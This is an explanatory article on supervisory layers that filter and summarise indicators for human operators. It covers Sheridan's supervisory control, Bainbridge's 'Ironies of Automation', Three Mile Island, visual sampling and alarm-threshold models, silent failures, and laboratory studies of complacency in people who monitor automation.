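# Supervisory interfaces that filter information for operators, and how relying on them fails

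## What a supervisory layer does and why operators depend on it

A supervisory layer is automation that reads many measurements from a large system and passes a summary of them to an operator, the person who watches the layer and must act when something goes wrong. Operators of power grids, chemical plants, aircraft and telephone networks work through such layers, and more recently so do operators of fleets of AI agents. Each measurement, such as the pressure in one pipe or the position of one circuit breaker, is called an indicator. The layer raises an alarm when it detects a condition that needs the operator's response.

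A supervisory layer saves operators a great deal of work, but it also means they know the system mostly through the layer, so a fault it fails to report may go unseen until it does damage. Engineers and psychologists have studied this dependence for decades, using mathematical models, working in laboratories, simulators and control rooms, and examining accidents.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call this way of working human supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped to develop the idea in the 1960s, and in 1983 he chaired a workshop on it for the US National Research Council. The workshop's report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), gave a strict definition and a broad one. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and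 then, and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop, which means it measures the process, acts on it and measures again. In the broad sense, the computer only has to make a complex transformation of data into an integrated display, or turn a general command into detailed actions, and it needs no loop of its own. A layer that only reports on the process fits the broad definition. Operators may be unable to tell which kind is running, because in both cases they see and act through the computer.

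The word "supervisory" comes from an analogy with a manager and staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed work and summarize the results for the manager. Sheridan and Hennessy put the computer in the place of the staff. They described at least two levels of computer. The upper computer deals with the operator and can serve many lower ones, each of which controls one task. The supervisory layer belongs at the upper level, between the subsystems and the person.

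Sheridan and Hennessy described the operator's job as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. A supervisory layer makes the monitoring easier. Sheridan and Hennessy argued that a person cannot be aware of every event in a complex system at once, and might not be able to weigh all the relevant factors even with access to all the data. Ideally, the system would therefore give the operator all the information that suits the decision at hand "but no more", in the most understandable form, and would call attention to failures.

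Giving operators the information they need "but no more" is difficult because someone has to decide in advance what a future decision will require. Sheridan and Hennessy recognized that the levels of such a system tend to hide one another's activity, which is efficient in normal operation but makes abnormal conditions very hard to assess.

*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, gives some evidence of how soon people run out of capacity. It describes an experiment in which people supervised simulated Tomahawk missiles that flew themselves. Performance and situation awareness fell significantly when each person had 16 missiles rather than 8 or 12, at both a slow and a fast pace of work. Studies of air traffic control showed a similar drop beyond 16 aircraft. Cummings and colleagues call these results narrow in scope, and the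 number 16 surely depends on the task. But the people in the missile experiment gave only high-level instructions and had no manual control, so automating the flying had not removed the limit on how much one person could follow.

### Four ways of filtering

Filtering means any reduction of indicators before display. Cummings and colleagues use the military term "data fusion" for much the same process, in which software filters raw information from separate sources and combines it into relevant groups before anyone sees it. Most filtering uses four operations, which designers usually combine.

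- Suppressing leaves an indicator or alarm off the display. If a crew has shut down a pump for repair, the layer can hold back the low-flow alarm from the pipe behind it.
- Grouping joins several signals under one entry. A severed telephone cable may take down two hundred circuits, and the layer can show one line for the cable instead of two hundred for the circuits.
- Ranking puts the signals in order of importance. A fall in reactor coolant pressure goes to the top of the list, and a fault in the lighting of a storeroom goes to the bottom.
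- Summarising replaces the signals with a new and shorter statement, such as a single figure for the health of a turbine or a paragraph on what a group of AI agents did overnight.

Each operation carries a different risk. When the layer suppresses a signal, the operator does not know that the signal exists. Grouping can hide a member that differs from the rest, as when one of the two hundred circuits fails for a reason unrelated to the cable. Ranking removes nothing, but an operator in a hurry may never reach the bottom of the list. A summary is the hardest to check because its words or figure match no single measurement that the operator could look up.

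Operators notice the loss of detail. Cummings and colleagues report early work in which military personnel tried two displays for matching missiles to missions. One showed detailed tables with light filtering, and the other showed graphics of options that a search algorithm had already narrowed. Users generally agreed that the detailed display caused excessive workload, but they felt that the graphical one left out too much to understand the problem fully. These opinions come from a preliminary study and do not show which display led to better choices. They are consistent with Sheridan and Hennessy's proposal, made two decades earlier, to provide both a display that gives direct access to the details and one that works through an intermediary, "an honest and trustworthy broker".

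Filtering goes together with management by exception, in which a person leaves the system alone unless it reports something unusual. The term has a narrower meaning in weapons control. The Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, has a semi-automatic mode in which an operator must approve each launch (management by consent) and an automatic mode in which the system launches unless the operator vetoes it (management by exception). According to Cummings and colleagues, the operator has about 15 seconds to veto a launch, which is too little time to rule out the false targets that the radar was known to produce when other Patriot batteries were nearby. Patriots shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, and Cummings and colleagues attribute both incidents at least partly to the automatic mode.

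Silence is treated as a signal under both meanings. When a Patriot is in automatic mode, the operator's silence counts as consent. Operators in a control room take the layer's silence as a sign that all is well, but they can't easily tell a healthy plant from a failed alarm system.

### Gathering and analysing, deciding and acting

A gauge with a warning light and an autopilot are both "automation", but it helps to distinguish them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) does this by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different level, and the model is meant to help them choose which functions to automate and how far. An older scale by Sheridan and Verplank has ten such levels, with the machine doing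 more of the task at each step.

A pure supervisory layer automates the first two stages, acquisition and analysis. It reads the indicators and works out which of them matter, and the operator decides what to do and does it. An automatic shutdown system also automates the decision and the action. Many plants have both. If the shutdown system breaks, an operator who still has good information may be able to step in. If the supervisory layer breaks, the operator still has the authority and controls to act, but nothing shows them that action is needed.

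However, analysis and decision are not fully separate, and the more a layer filters, the less it leaves for the operator to decide. When it suppresses an alarm, for example, it in effect decides that nobody needs to act, and the operator has no chance to disagree.

Not everyone thinks the model predicts behaviour well, either. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models of this type may not describe what operators do in complex systems, which leaves a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and real life. They wanted research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real control rooms face. Their criticism concerns predictions of human performance, so the four stages can still be used as labels for the parts of a machine, which is the safer way to use them.

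### Three Mile Island and the need for a filter

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 is the standard example of what happens when signals reach operators almost unfiltered. It began when a main feedwater pump failed and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should, but then stuck open. Coolant escaped through the valve, and the core overheated and partly melted.

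At Three Mile Island, one alarm sounded in the control room, followed by many more. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a campaign group's retelling, puts the number at 100 within minutes, while Cummings and colleagues report hundreds over a very short period. Craig Faust, one of the two operators at the panel, later told the official commission of inquiry that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it was not "giving us any useful information". Cummings and colleagues write that the crew coped by fixing on several wrong explanations and ignoring some of the information that did not fit.

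A panel like that one is technically a filter, because each alarm stays dark while its indicator is within limits. On an ordinary day, this removes nearly everything. But one event in a connected plant can push many indicators past their limits together, so the filtering fails when operators have the least time to read. Suppressing the consequences of a known event, grouping related alarms and ranking the rest are attempts to keep the filtering effective under those conditions.

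A better filter might not have saved the core. The controllers had no indication that the valve had stuck open, Cummings and colleagues note, and no instrument showed the coolant level in the core, so the crew judged it from the level in another vessel, the pressuriser. A filter cannot display a measurement that nobody takes. Three Mile Island Alert also partly blames the operators' training. The accident is therefore good evidence that people cannot use a hundred alarms in a few minutes, but much weaker evidence about how much a different panel would have changed. The industry's response did include new displays of a few key safety values.

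### Bainbridge's argument

Operators may need a supervisory layer because they receive too many signals or because they receive too few. The classic statement of the second reason is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge of University College London. She describes how a designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible, which leaves the operator to watch the automation and take over, or call somebody who can, when it fails.

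People are bad at that kind of watching. In 1950, Norman Mackworth published experiments on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare signals. Drawing on them, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. In a well-automated plant, very little happens for months at a time. She concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults, and that an automatic alarm system with sound signals has to do it for them.

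But an alarm system is also automation that rarely goes wrong, so Bainbridge asks "who notices when the alarm system is not working properly". The operator is unlikely to notice, because people do not monitor automation effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time.

She considered the obvious remedies and found problems with each. Plant managers can make operators keep a log of readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Designers can display the correct range next to each value, but operators will not watch that screen either if the computer hardly ever fails, and a computer that can generate the correct range could just as well do the comparing. Deliberately making the computer fail more often could keep operators alert, but they would trust the system less. She did accept that where a person must notice a rare event quickly, the designer has to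 provide artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". A second alarm system can make an unnoticed failure less likely, provided that the same fault does not disable both, but operators may also fail to notice when the second system breaks.

Operators often cannot check the layer's work. If designers installed a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, no person can confirm in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which the whole system performed worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, whatever its real record. They mention relative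 novices who handed a task to an algorithm despite readily available evidence that the novices did it better and faster themselves.

Relying on the layer also leaves operators less prepared to respond to an alarm. Bainbridge wrote that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who relies on the layer for monitoring starts to learn what the process is doing only when the alarm sounds.

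Bainbridge's most practical advice is that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She opposed designing machines to decline gradually, as human performance does, because a gradual decline is hard to spot. Automatic control can also hide a fault in the plant by compensating for it. Suppose a tank springs a slow leak and a controller opens the inlet valve a little wider each hour to keep the level steady. The level indicator looks normal until the valve is fully open, when the controller can no longer compensate and the level drops. She therefore wanted automation to monitor the variables for unusual movements too, which here would mean an alarm on the valve.

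The advice is awkward to apply to an alarm system. Unlike a stopped controller, which eventually upsets the process, a stopped alarm system is silent, just as it is when everything is fine. A failure that looks to the operator like a quiet, healthy system is a silent failure. One such failure left the operators of an Ohio utility without working alarms before the North American blackout of August 2003.

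*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that argues from other people's experiments and from knowledge of industrial plants; Bainbridge ran no experiments of her own for it. The half-hour limit is the step most open to doubt, since it comes from tasks in which people watched for rare signals and had little else to do, and control room operators seldom have so little to do. Her main question doesn't rely on that number, only on the weaker premise that people check reliable automation less than is needed to catch its rare failures.

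### Three risks

An operator who relies on a supervisory layer can miss a real fault in three ways.

The layer may stop working because its software crashes, its data feed freezes, or its speaker loses power. This is an inconvenience if the operator can see that it has stopped, but if it fails silently, the operator goes on trusting a display that no longer reflects the system.

The layer may contain a design oversight, a flaw in what its designers built it to detect or show. It runs exactly as programmed but hides the fault or doesn't check for it. The missing coolant measurement at Three Mile Island is an example.

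Or the layer may show the fault properly while the operator is distracted by another task or less attentive after months of quiet. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors standard, lists distraction from the primary task, boredom and complacency among the possible effects of automation. Complacency here means checking automation less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant, so that its failures go unnoticed. It also worsens the other two risks, because a complacent operator takes longer to notice that a layer has stopped working or has a blind spot.

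Most cases fall into three types. If the layer was not running as built, the case is a stopped layer. If it was running as built but did not present the fault in a way that a person on watch could be expected to notice, the case is a design oversight. If it did present the fault that way, the remaining explanation is the operator's attention.

An alarm that an operator has switched off is harder to classify. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, count switching automation off, as well as on, as part of its ordinary use. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators put the process on manual. Suppose an operator disables a low-pressure alarm that has sounded falsely all afternoon, and the pressure really does fall at midnight, when a new shift is in the room.

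To the new shift, this looks just like a silent failure, but the layer was working as built. It offered a way to disable the alarm and somebody used it, which rules out the first risk. Which of the remaining risks applies depends on the display. If the screen gave no lasting sign that the alarm was off, the case is a design oversight, because the designers let one person remove a warning without the next person's knowledge. If a clear notice stayed on the screen all evening and nobody acted on it, the failure was one of attention. In either case, the afternoon's false alarms also indicate a design problem, since an alarm that worked properly would have given the operator much less reason to switch it off.

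## What models predict about monitoring load, lost information and undetected failure

Simple mathematical models can roughly estimate the amount of work a supervisory layer saves and the extent of the faults it can hide. The results depend heavily on the models' assumptions, some of which describe a control room poorly.

### The load of watching every indicator

Aircraft designers in the 1950s worried that each new instrument might overload the pilot's eyes, but they couldn't calculate whether it would. John Senders, a human factors researcher, proposed a way to do so. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) set out the theory at length and tested it in the laboratory in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*.

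The theory treats looking at a dial as sampling a signal. A pointer's movement is a mixture of slow and fast components, and the frequency of the fastest one is the signal's bandwidth, W. Under a theorem from communications engineering, an observer must look at least 2W times a second to reconstruct the whole movement from separate looks. If the fastest component takes 100 seconds per cycle, W is 0.01 hertz (cycles per second) and the observer must look at least every 50 seconds.

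Multiplying the number of looks per second by the length of a look gives the share of the observer's time that one dial takes up. Adding these shares gives the total load:

load = sum over all dials of (2W × viewing time)

At a load of 1, the observer has no time left for anything else.

In an invented example, a control room has 200 indicators, each with a bandwidth of 0.01 hertz and each taking half a second to read. The load is 200 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2.0, or twice the time one operator has. If a supervisory layer groups the indicators into 20 summary tiles with the same bandwidth and viewing time, the load falls to 0.2, or 12 seconds in every minute.

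The example gives a tile the same bandwidth and viewing time as a single indicator. The bandwidth is reasonable if the tile shows a total or an average, because adding slow signals together doesn't produce a faster one. The viewing time is more doubtful, because a tile that stands for ten indicators might well take longer to read than a dial. Senders and colleagues calculated viewing time as K × log₂(A/E) + C, where A is the typical size of the pointer's movement, E is the acceptable reading error, K is the time needed to take in one bit, and C is the fixed time for moving and settling the eyes. Each time the acceptable error halves, a look takes K seconds longer. In the example, however, each tile could take 2.5 seconds to read before the load reached 1.

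A load below 1 does not guarantee that the operator sees everything in time. Senders and colleagues assumed that people attend to one source at a time, so sources that need attention at the same time form a queue, and an event can end before the operator looks at its dial. If each look takes half a second, the standard formula for a queue with random arrivals and fixed viewing times gives an average wait of 0.06 seconds at a load of 0.2, 2.25 seconds at 0.9, and more than 12 seconds at 0.98. None of these waits matters much for an indicator that needs a look every 50 seconds.

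However, the example assumes normal operation. If an upset made all 20 tiles change ten times as fast, their load would rise from 0.2 to 2.0, the same as the load from the 200 separate indicators in normal operation. The alarm panel at Three Mile Island overloaded its operators in a similar way.

*Human Visual Sampling Processes* (Senders, Carbonell and Ward, 1969) lists the assumptions behind sampling models of this kind: visual attention makes up most of the operator's workload; each signal demands attention according to its own characteristics and how precisely the operator must read it; the operator handles one signal at a time; and the probability of a failure equals the probability that two or more signals demand attention at once.

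The formula also assumes that operators want to reconstruct every signal, but most only check whether a reading is within limits, as both the 1966 and the 1969 work acknowledged. They should recheck a pointer soon if it is close to a limit, but can leave it for a while if it is in the middle of its range. If they can also see how fast a pointer is moving, they can wait twice as long between looks. In the example, that would cut the load of the 200 indicators from 2.0 to 1.0, which still leaves no spare time.

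Experiments support the general idea better than the exact rule. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes an early test in which five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Looks per second rose almost linearly with bandwidth, by 2.44 for each hertz, fairly close to the predicted 2. When Senders later had five high school students watch six dials, the rise was again almost linear, but only 0.61 for each hertz. The students looked at the slow dials more often than the rule requires and at the fast ones less often.

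The dials' bandwidths add up to 1.2 hertz in both the four-dial and six-dial experiments, so the rule requires 2.4 looks a second in each. The fitted lines imply about 3.1 looks a second for the four dials and 1.8 for the six, so something other than bandwidth must have affected how people looked. Senders suggested that observers forget what a slow dial showed and go back to it sooner than its movement requires.

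Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial task with 86 university students, a modern eye tracker and seven 90-second videos. The slopes were between 0.61 and 0.68, very close to the earlier result. The students did not look at regular intervals. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and they were also more likely to look at a dial when its pointer was moving fast. The slope was 1.00 when the fast dials were in the middle of the screen and 0.44 when they were at the outer edges.

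The students pressed the key within half a second of a crossing only about half the time. They did so for 31% of crossings on the slowest dial and at least 47% on each of the others. Operators seldom look at a slow indicator, so they can easily miss the moment it crosses its threshold. But the low scores reflect the pace of the experiment, in which pointers crossed their thresholds about once a second, unlike in any control room.

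*On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) concludes that Senders's findings replicate and that his models are still useful. A further replication, *Expectancy or Salience*, found that both salience (how much a dial stands out) and bandwidth guide attention. Both results fit the cautious view that the formula is fairly good at estimating whether a set of displays far exceeds one person's capacity, but poor at predicting where that person will look at a given moment.

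Overloaded people do not always reduce their work sensibly. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) had 16 people direct teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a building. Results were best with four to six robots. With eight, people collected no more objects and lost more robots. They could have left two robots idle and scored as well as with six, but only three people did so.

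Crandall and colleagues then tried computing which robot the operator should attend to next. They concluded that operators should treat the result as guidance rather than an order, because small changes in the situation can make the model's predictions badly wrong. The same caution applies to a layer that uses a model to rank alarms by importance.

The sampling theory is most limited when applied to quiet control rooms. Senders and colleagues meant it for operators near their peak load, and wrote that the underloaded case was harder to analyse and, for many practical purposes, less important. A good supervisory layer keeps its operator underloaded for nearly the whole shift. The calculation shows that an operator with 20 tiles has time to look at them all, but it can't show that the operator will do so, and Bainbridge's argument about vigilance gives reason to doubt it.

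### What a summary cannot show

When the load falls from 2.0 to 0.2, the operator loses information. The readings of all the indicators form a list of numbers, x, and the figures on the operator's screen form a shorter list, y. If the layer computes each figure as a weighted sum of the readings, with fixed weights, then y = Cx, where C is the table of weights.

When the readings change by an amount d, the screen changes by Cd. If Cd is zero, the screen does not change, however large d is. Suppose two pipes each carry 50 litres a second and the layer shows only their total. A valve sticks, and the flows shift to 30 and 70. The changes of −20 and +20 cancel, so the total stays at 100. No alarm on the total can detect this, whatever its threshold, and neither can an operator who watches the screen constantly.

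A linear summary with fewer figures than there are independent indicators always loses some information. If 20 tiles summarize 200 indicators, the readings can change in 200 independent ways but the tiles in at most 20, so at least 180 independent patterns of change leave every tile unchanged. Most of these patterns may never occur in practice, but the summary can hide a real fault that produces one of them or comes close.

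Few faults cancel out perfectly, so faults that nearly cancel out are probably the more common problem. Suppose a telephone company's supervisory layer shows total traffic, and one region carries 4% of it. If that region loses 75% of its calls, the total falls by 0.04 × 0.75, or 3%. If traffic normally swings by 5% from one hour to the next, the drop would not stand out, even though most calls in the region are failing. An outage at the Australian telephone company Optus raised the same problem. A separate figure for each region would show the loss at once, but every extra figure adds to the operator's monitoring load.

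Summaries that can't be described by a table of weights also have blind spots. A tile that takes the colour of its worst indicator shows the first fault in a group well, but once it is red, a second fault of the same severity does not change the tile. In general, if two plant states produce the same screen, the operator cannot tell from the screen which state the plant is in.

An operator who watches for a while may recover some of what a single glance misses. In the two-pipe example, suppose each pipe feeds its own tank and the layer also shows the level of one tank. The total flow still doesn't reveal the change, but the tank level drifts. Information is permanently lost only when a change in the system's state never affects the display. Control engineers call such states unobservable.

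In *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems*, Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020) use this idea to design displays. They treat the interface as the matrix C and search for the smallest set of sensors that still gives the user enough information for the task. In their example, a robot with a camera mounted on top moves along a line, and the user must keep its speed above a minimum. The available sensors measure the robot's position, speed and acceleration, and the camera's direction.

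A display of speed alone is enough. So is a display of position alone, because the user can judge speed from how quickly the position changes. Acceleration alone is not enough, since the user would have to add it up over time from a known starting speed, and the camera's direction is unrelated to speed. Of the 15 possible combinations of sensors, the 12 that include speed or position are sufficient.

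Large systems have too many possible combinations of sensors to try them all. Two hundred candidate sensors give about 10⁶⁰ combinations. Vinod and colleagues address this partly by discarding sensors that contribute nothing to the task and partly by adding sensors one at a time, each time choosing the one that contributes the most new information. The second method does not always find the smallest display, but there is a mathematical limit on how far off it can be. They applied their methods to a standard test model of a power grid with 118 nodes.

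With this approach, designers can check a condition instead of guessing which indicators matter. It helps less with faults, because Vinod and colleagues assume that engineers know the system's dynamics and that the automation works correctly. A display that is sufficient for a working robot may not be sufficient for a broken one. The smallest sufficient set contains no spare sensors, so if the only sensor on the screen freezes, the user has nothing to compare it with. A display meant to reveal failures needs some of the redundancy that this method removes.

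Another doubt is that the method requires the display to show more information when the user trusts the automation less, and allows it to show less when trust is high. In the robot example, a user with the lowest trust needs both position and camera direction. The rule makes sense for someone inclined to switch the automation off, but it is backwards for a complacent operator, who trusts the automation too much. Vinod and colleagues say that they concentrated on low trust and that extensions to excessive trust may be possible.

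### The alarm and the person as a pair

If the telephone company set its alarm to sound at a 3% fall in traffic, it might catch the regional failure, but ordinary swings would also set the alarm off repeatedly. How useful a sensitive alarm is depends on how rare real faults are, and rarity matters more than most people expect.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks the layer makes, and that the alarm sounds in 99% of checks with a fault and 1% of checks without one. In 100,000 checks, the alarm sounds for 99 of the 100 faults and in 999 of the 99,900 healthy checks. The operator therefore hears 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are real. This share, called the predictive value, is about 9%.

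Better detection would hardly raise the alarm's predictive value. Even an alarm that caught every fault would have a predictive value of only 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 50%. The calculation assumes that checks are independent, which is rarely true in a plant where a faulty sensor can trip the same alarm repeatedly.

An operator who hears such an alarm is right to think that it is probably false, and people do tend to respond less to alarms with a poor record. Whether they should ignore it is another matter. Greenstein and Rouse, in *A Model of Human Event Detection in Multiple Process Monitoring Situations*, express the choice as a comparison. A person should respond when the odds that an event has occurred exceed this ratio:

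(value of a correct "no" + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a correct "yes" + cost of a miss)

A predictive value of 9% means the odds that a fault is real are about 1 to 10. The operator should therefore respond if ignoring a real fault would do more than about ten times as much harm as responding to a false alarm. That is surely true of a possible toxic gas leak, but not of a storeroom light.

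Greenstein and Rouse had eight people look for abnormal behaviour in nine simulated processes, and their model closely matched most people's performance in the final session. However, they had adjusted three of the model's settings to fit each person, including the response threshold, so the match is weak evidence that people weigh costs in this way.

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analysed an alarm and its operator as one detection system. Both observe noisy, partly overlapping information about the same process. The alarm sounds when its evidence passes a threshold, and the operator may then examine the data and confirm or reject the alarm. The analysis showed that the system's performance depends heavily on how the operator's way of monitoring interacts with the alarm's threshold. The threshold that gives the alarm alone its best balance of detections and false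 alarms is not the best one for the alarm and operator together, yet designers usually consider only the alarm when they set it.

A simpler calculation than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose that the 100,000 checks take place over a month, that a missed fault is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and that the alarm's evidence follows normal distributions with equal spread in healthy and faulty conditions. The setting with 99% detection and 1% false alarms is then best for the alarm alone. But it produces about 37 alarms a day, and the operator has time to investigate only ten. If the operator picks them at random and always recognises a real fault on inspection, the alarm and operator together find about 27 of the month's 100 faults.

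Raising the threshold on the same alarm until the false alarm rate falls to 0.1% also lowers detection to about 94%. The alarm alone is then worse by the designer's measure, because it misses six faults instead of one. But it gives 194 alarms a month, or between six and seven a day, so the operator can investigate every one, and the operator and alarm together find 94 faults.

| Setting | Faults detected by the alarm | Alarms in the month | Predictive value | Faults found by the pair |
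|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the alarm alone | 99 of 100 | 1,098 | 9% | 27 |
| Higher threshold | 94 of 100 | 194 | 48% | 94 |

The advantage depends on the limit of ten investigations a day. With enough staff to investigate 37, the original setting would lead to more faults being found, 99 against 94. A small plant might also do better with the original setting. If the layer makes 10,000 checks a year, slightly more than one an hour, that setting gives about 100 false alarms, or two a week. Operators can easily handle that many, even though the predictive value is still 9%. Sorkin and Woods similarly conclude that designers can gain a great deal by adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload.

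The analysis is theoretical and can't give the right threshold for a particular control room. To set one, an engineer would need to know how many alarms the operators actually investigate, how they choose among them, and how often they reject a true alarm.

### How long a dead layer goes unnoticed

The same hypothetical alarm is much more reliable when it is silent. At the original setting, it stays silent in 98,902 checks, and only one of those has a fault. Silence is therefore strong evidence that there is no fault, but only while the layer is working, because a layer that has stopped is silent whether or not there is a fault.

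Reliability engineers have a short formula for how much of the time a device is dead without anyone knowing. Suppose that a layer fails silently λ times a year on average and that engineers test it every T years. A failure can happen at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval, T/2. Multiplying the number of failures a year by the time each one stays hidden gives the fraction of time dead:

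fraction of time dead ≈ λT/2

The formula assumes that silent failures occur at a constant rate, that each test finds all of them, and that engineers repair the layer immediately. It is a good approximation when λT is small. If a layer fails silently 0.2 times a year, yearly testing gives a fraction of 0.2 × 1/2, or 10%, compared with an exact figure of 9.4%. Weekly testing reduces the fraction to about 0.2%.

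The assumption about the test is the most doubtful. A liveness check, which tests whether the layer's software is running, can pass while the data feed is frozen, an alarm rule is missing or the loudspeaker is broken. An end-to-end test feeds in a known fault and checks that the alarm reaches the operator, so it covers the whole path, at least for that fault.

Suppose that the weekly test can detect only half of the layer's silent failures, and that a thorough yearly test finds the rest. The half that the weekly test detects leaves the layer dead only 0.1% of the time. The other half occurs at a rate of 0.1 failures a year and stays hidden for six months on average, so it leaves the layer dead 5% of the time. Testing for more kinds of failure would therefore reduce dead time far more than running the weekly test every minute, which would save only the 0.1%.

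For a plant with ten real faults a year, these fractions give the following numbers of missed faults. All the figures are illustrative and assume that a working layer catches every fault.

| Testing | Time dead | Faults missed per year | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test every year | 10% | 1 | one a year |
| Full test every week | 0.2% | 0.02 | one in 50 years |
| Weekly test of half the failures, full test every year | 5% | 0.5 | one in two years |

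The third row would be much worse without the yearly test, because failures that the weekly test cannot detect would then last indefinitely. After ten years, there would be a 63% chance that the layer had already failed in one of these ways while still passing every weekly test.

The conversion into missed faults is pessimistic in assuming that operators never learn of a fault the layer missed. If the first missed fault does visible damage, someone will probably discover that the layer has failed and repair it. Each silent failure then leads to at most one missed fault, and with yearly testing the expected number of missed faults falls from one a year to 0.18 a year, or about one every five and a half years.

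The table's estimates are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that the layer's failures and the plant's faults are unrelated. A storm can bring down both a power line and the data link that reports on it. If one fault in ten also disabled the layer, one fault a year would go undetected for this reason alone, even with a perfect weekly test. Preventing this would require a separate alarm path that the same event leaves intact.

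A layer's false alarms also help operators notice sooner that it has stopped working. The small plant with 10,000 checks a year gets about 110 alarms at the original setting, 100 of them false. If alarms arrive at random, the chance of a given month without one is about 1 in 10,000, so an attentive operator would suspect a fault. At the higher threshold, the plant gets only about 19 alarms a year, and the chance of a silent month rises to about one in five, so nobody would think it odd. The higher threshold raises the predictive value from 9% to 48% but makes a failed layer harder to notice, so the plant needs frequent end-to-end tests to replace the evidence that the false alarms provided.

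## What laboratory experiments show about people who monitor automation

Since the 1960s, psychologists and engineers have tested in the laboratory whether people check automation when they have time to. In most experiments, participants monitor automation that sometimes fails, and researchers count how many of the failures the participants catch.

### Steady automation and divided attention

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. The participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed, and it did miss some. The routine worked much like a small supervisory layer, except that the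 indicators stayed on the screen where the participants could check them.

In one experiment, participants monitored an automated routine that detected malfunctions. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at detecting the malfunctions it missed than people with the variable one. Parasuraman and colleagues called this the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance.

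*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, gives detection rates from a study with the same kinds of task. People who monitored the engine themselves while tracking and managing fuel detected 70% of its malfunctions. When automation monitored the engine and they only had to back it up, they detected fewer than 40%. Pilots with the automation detected fewer than 60%.

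Even at these rates, people can catch more faults with automation than without it. Suppose an alarm system catches 90 of 100 faults, and an operator catches 70% of faults when working alone but only 40% of those the alarm system misses. Together they catch 94 faults, compared with 70 for the operator alone. But a designer who assumed the operator would still catch 70% of the alarm system's misses would expect three undetected faults instead of six.

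When participants in the 1993 study only had to watch the automation, they detected its failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether its reliability was constant. They missed failures when they also had to use their hands and eyes for two other tasks, so divided attention explains the misses better than poor eyesight or a confusing display.

Moving the automated task to the centre of the screen does not seem to eliminate complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes two research teams that tried this without success. Poor automation does not make people fully alert either. In an experiment the paper also describes, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but they still did worse than people who did the task by hand.

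### Rare failures and wandering minds

The automation in these experiments failed many times in a session. Molloy and Parasuraman, in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), used automation that failed only once, either early or late in a 30-minute session. Among people who also had manual tasks, fewer noticed the failure when it came late. Each participant had only one failure to notice or miss, so the estimates are less precise than detection rates over dozens of failures. But the design is closer to conditions in a control room, where the filtering layer may run for years before it fails.

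In simpler tasks, too, people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are less probable. Manly and colleagues found this in an experiment reviewed in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017).

People can also lose track of a display even when they have no other task, because their minds wander. In a simulator study by Casner and Schooler, which Gouraud and colleagues also describe, pilots flew the approach to an airport and reported at set times what they were thinking about. Their minds wandered more at higher levels of automation, when they were not interacting with the system. Automation had given them time to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to spend it on unrelated thoughts.

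If people's minds wander because they trust the automation, unreliable automation should keep them more attentive. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested this with 16 volunteers from their own workplace, a French aerospace laboratory. The volunteers watched an autopilot steer a drone around obstacles and stepped in when it chose the wrong side. It chose wrongly in 27 of 67 encounters in one session and in only 5 in another, held on a different day. About every two minutes, the volunteers answered a questionnaire about where their attention had been.

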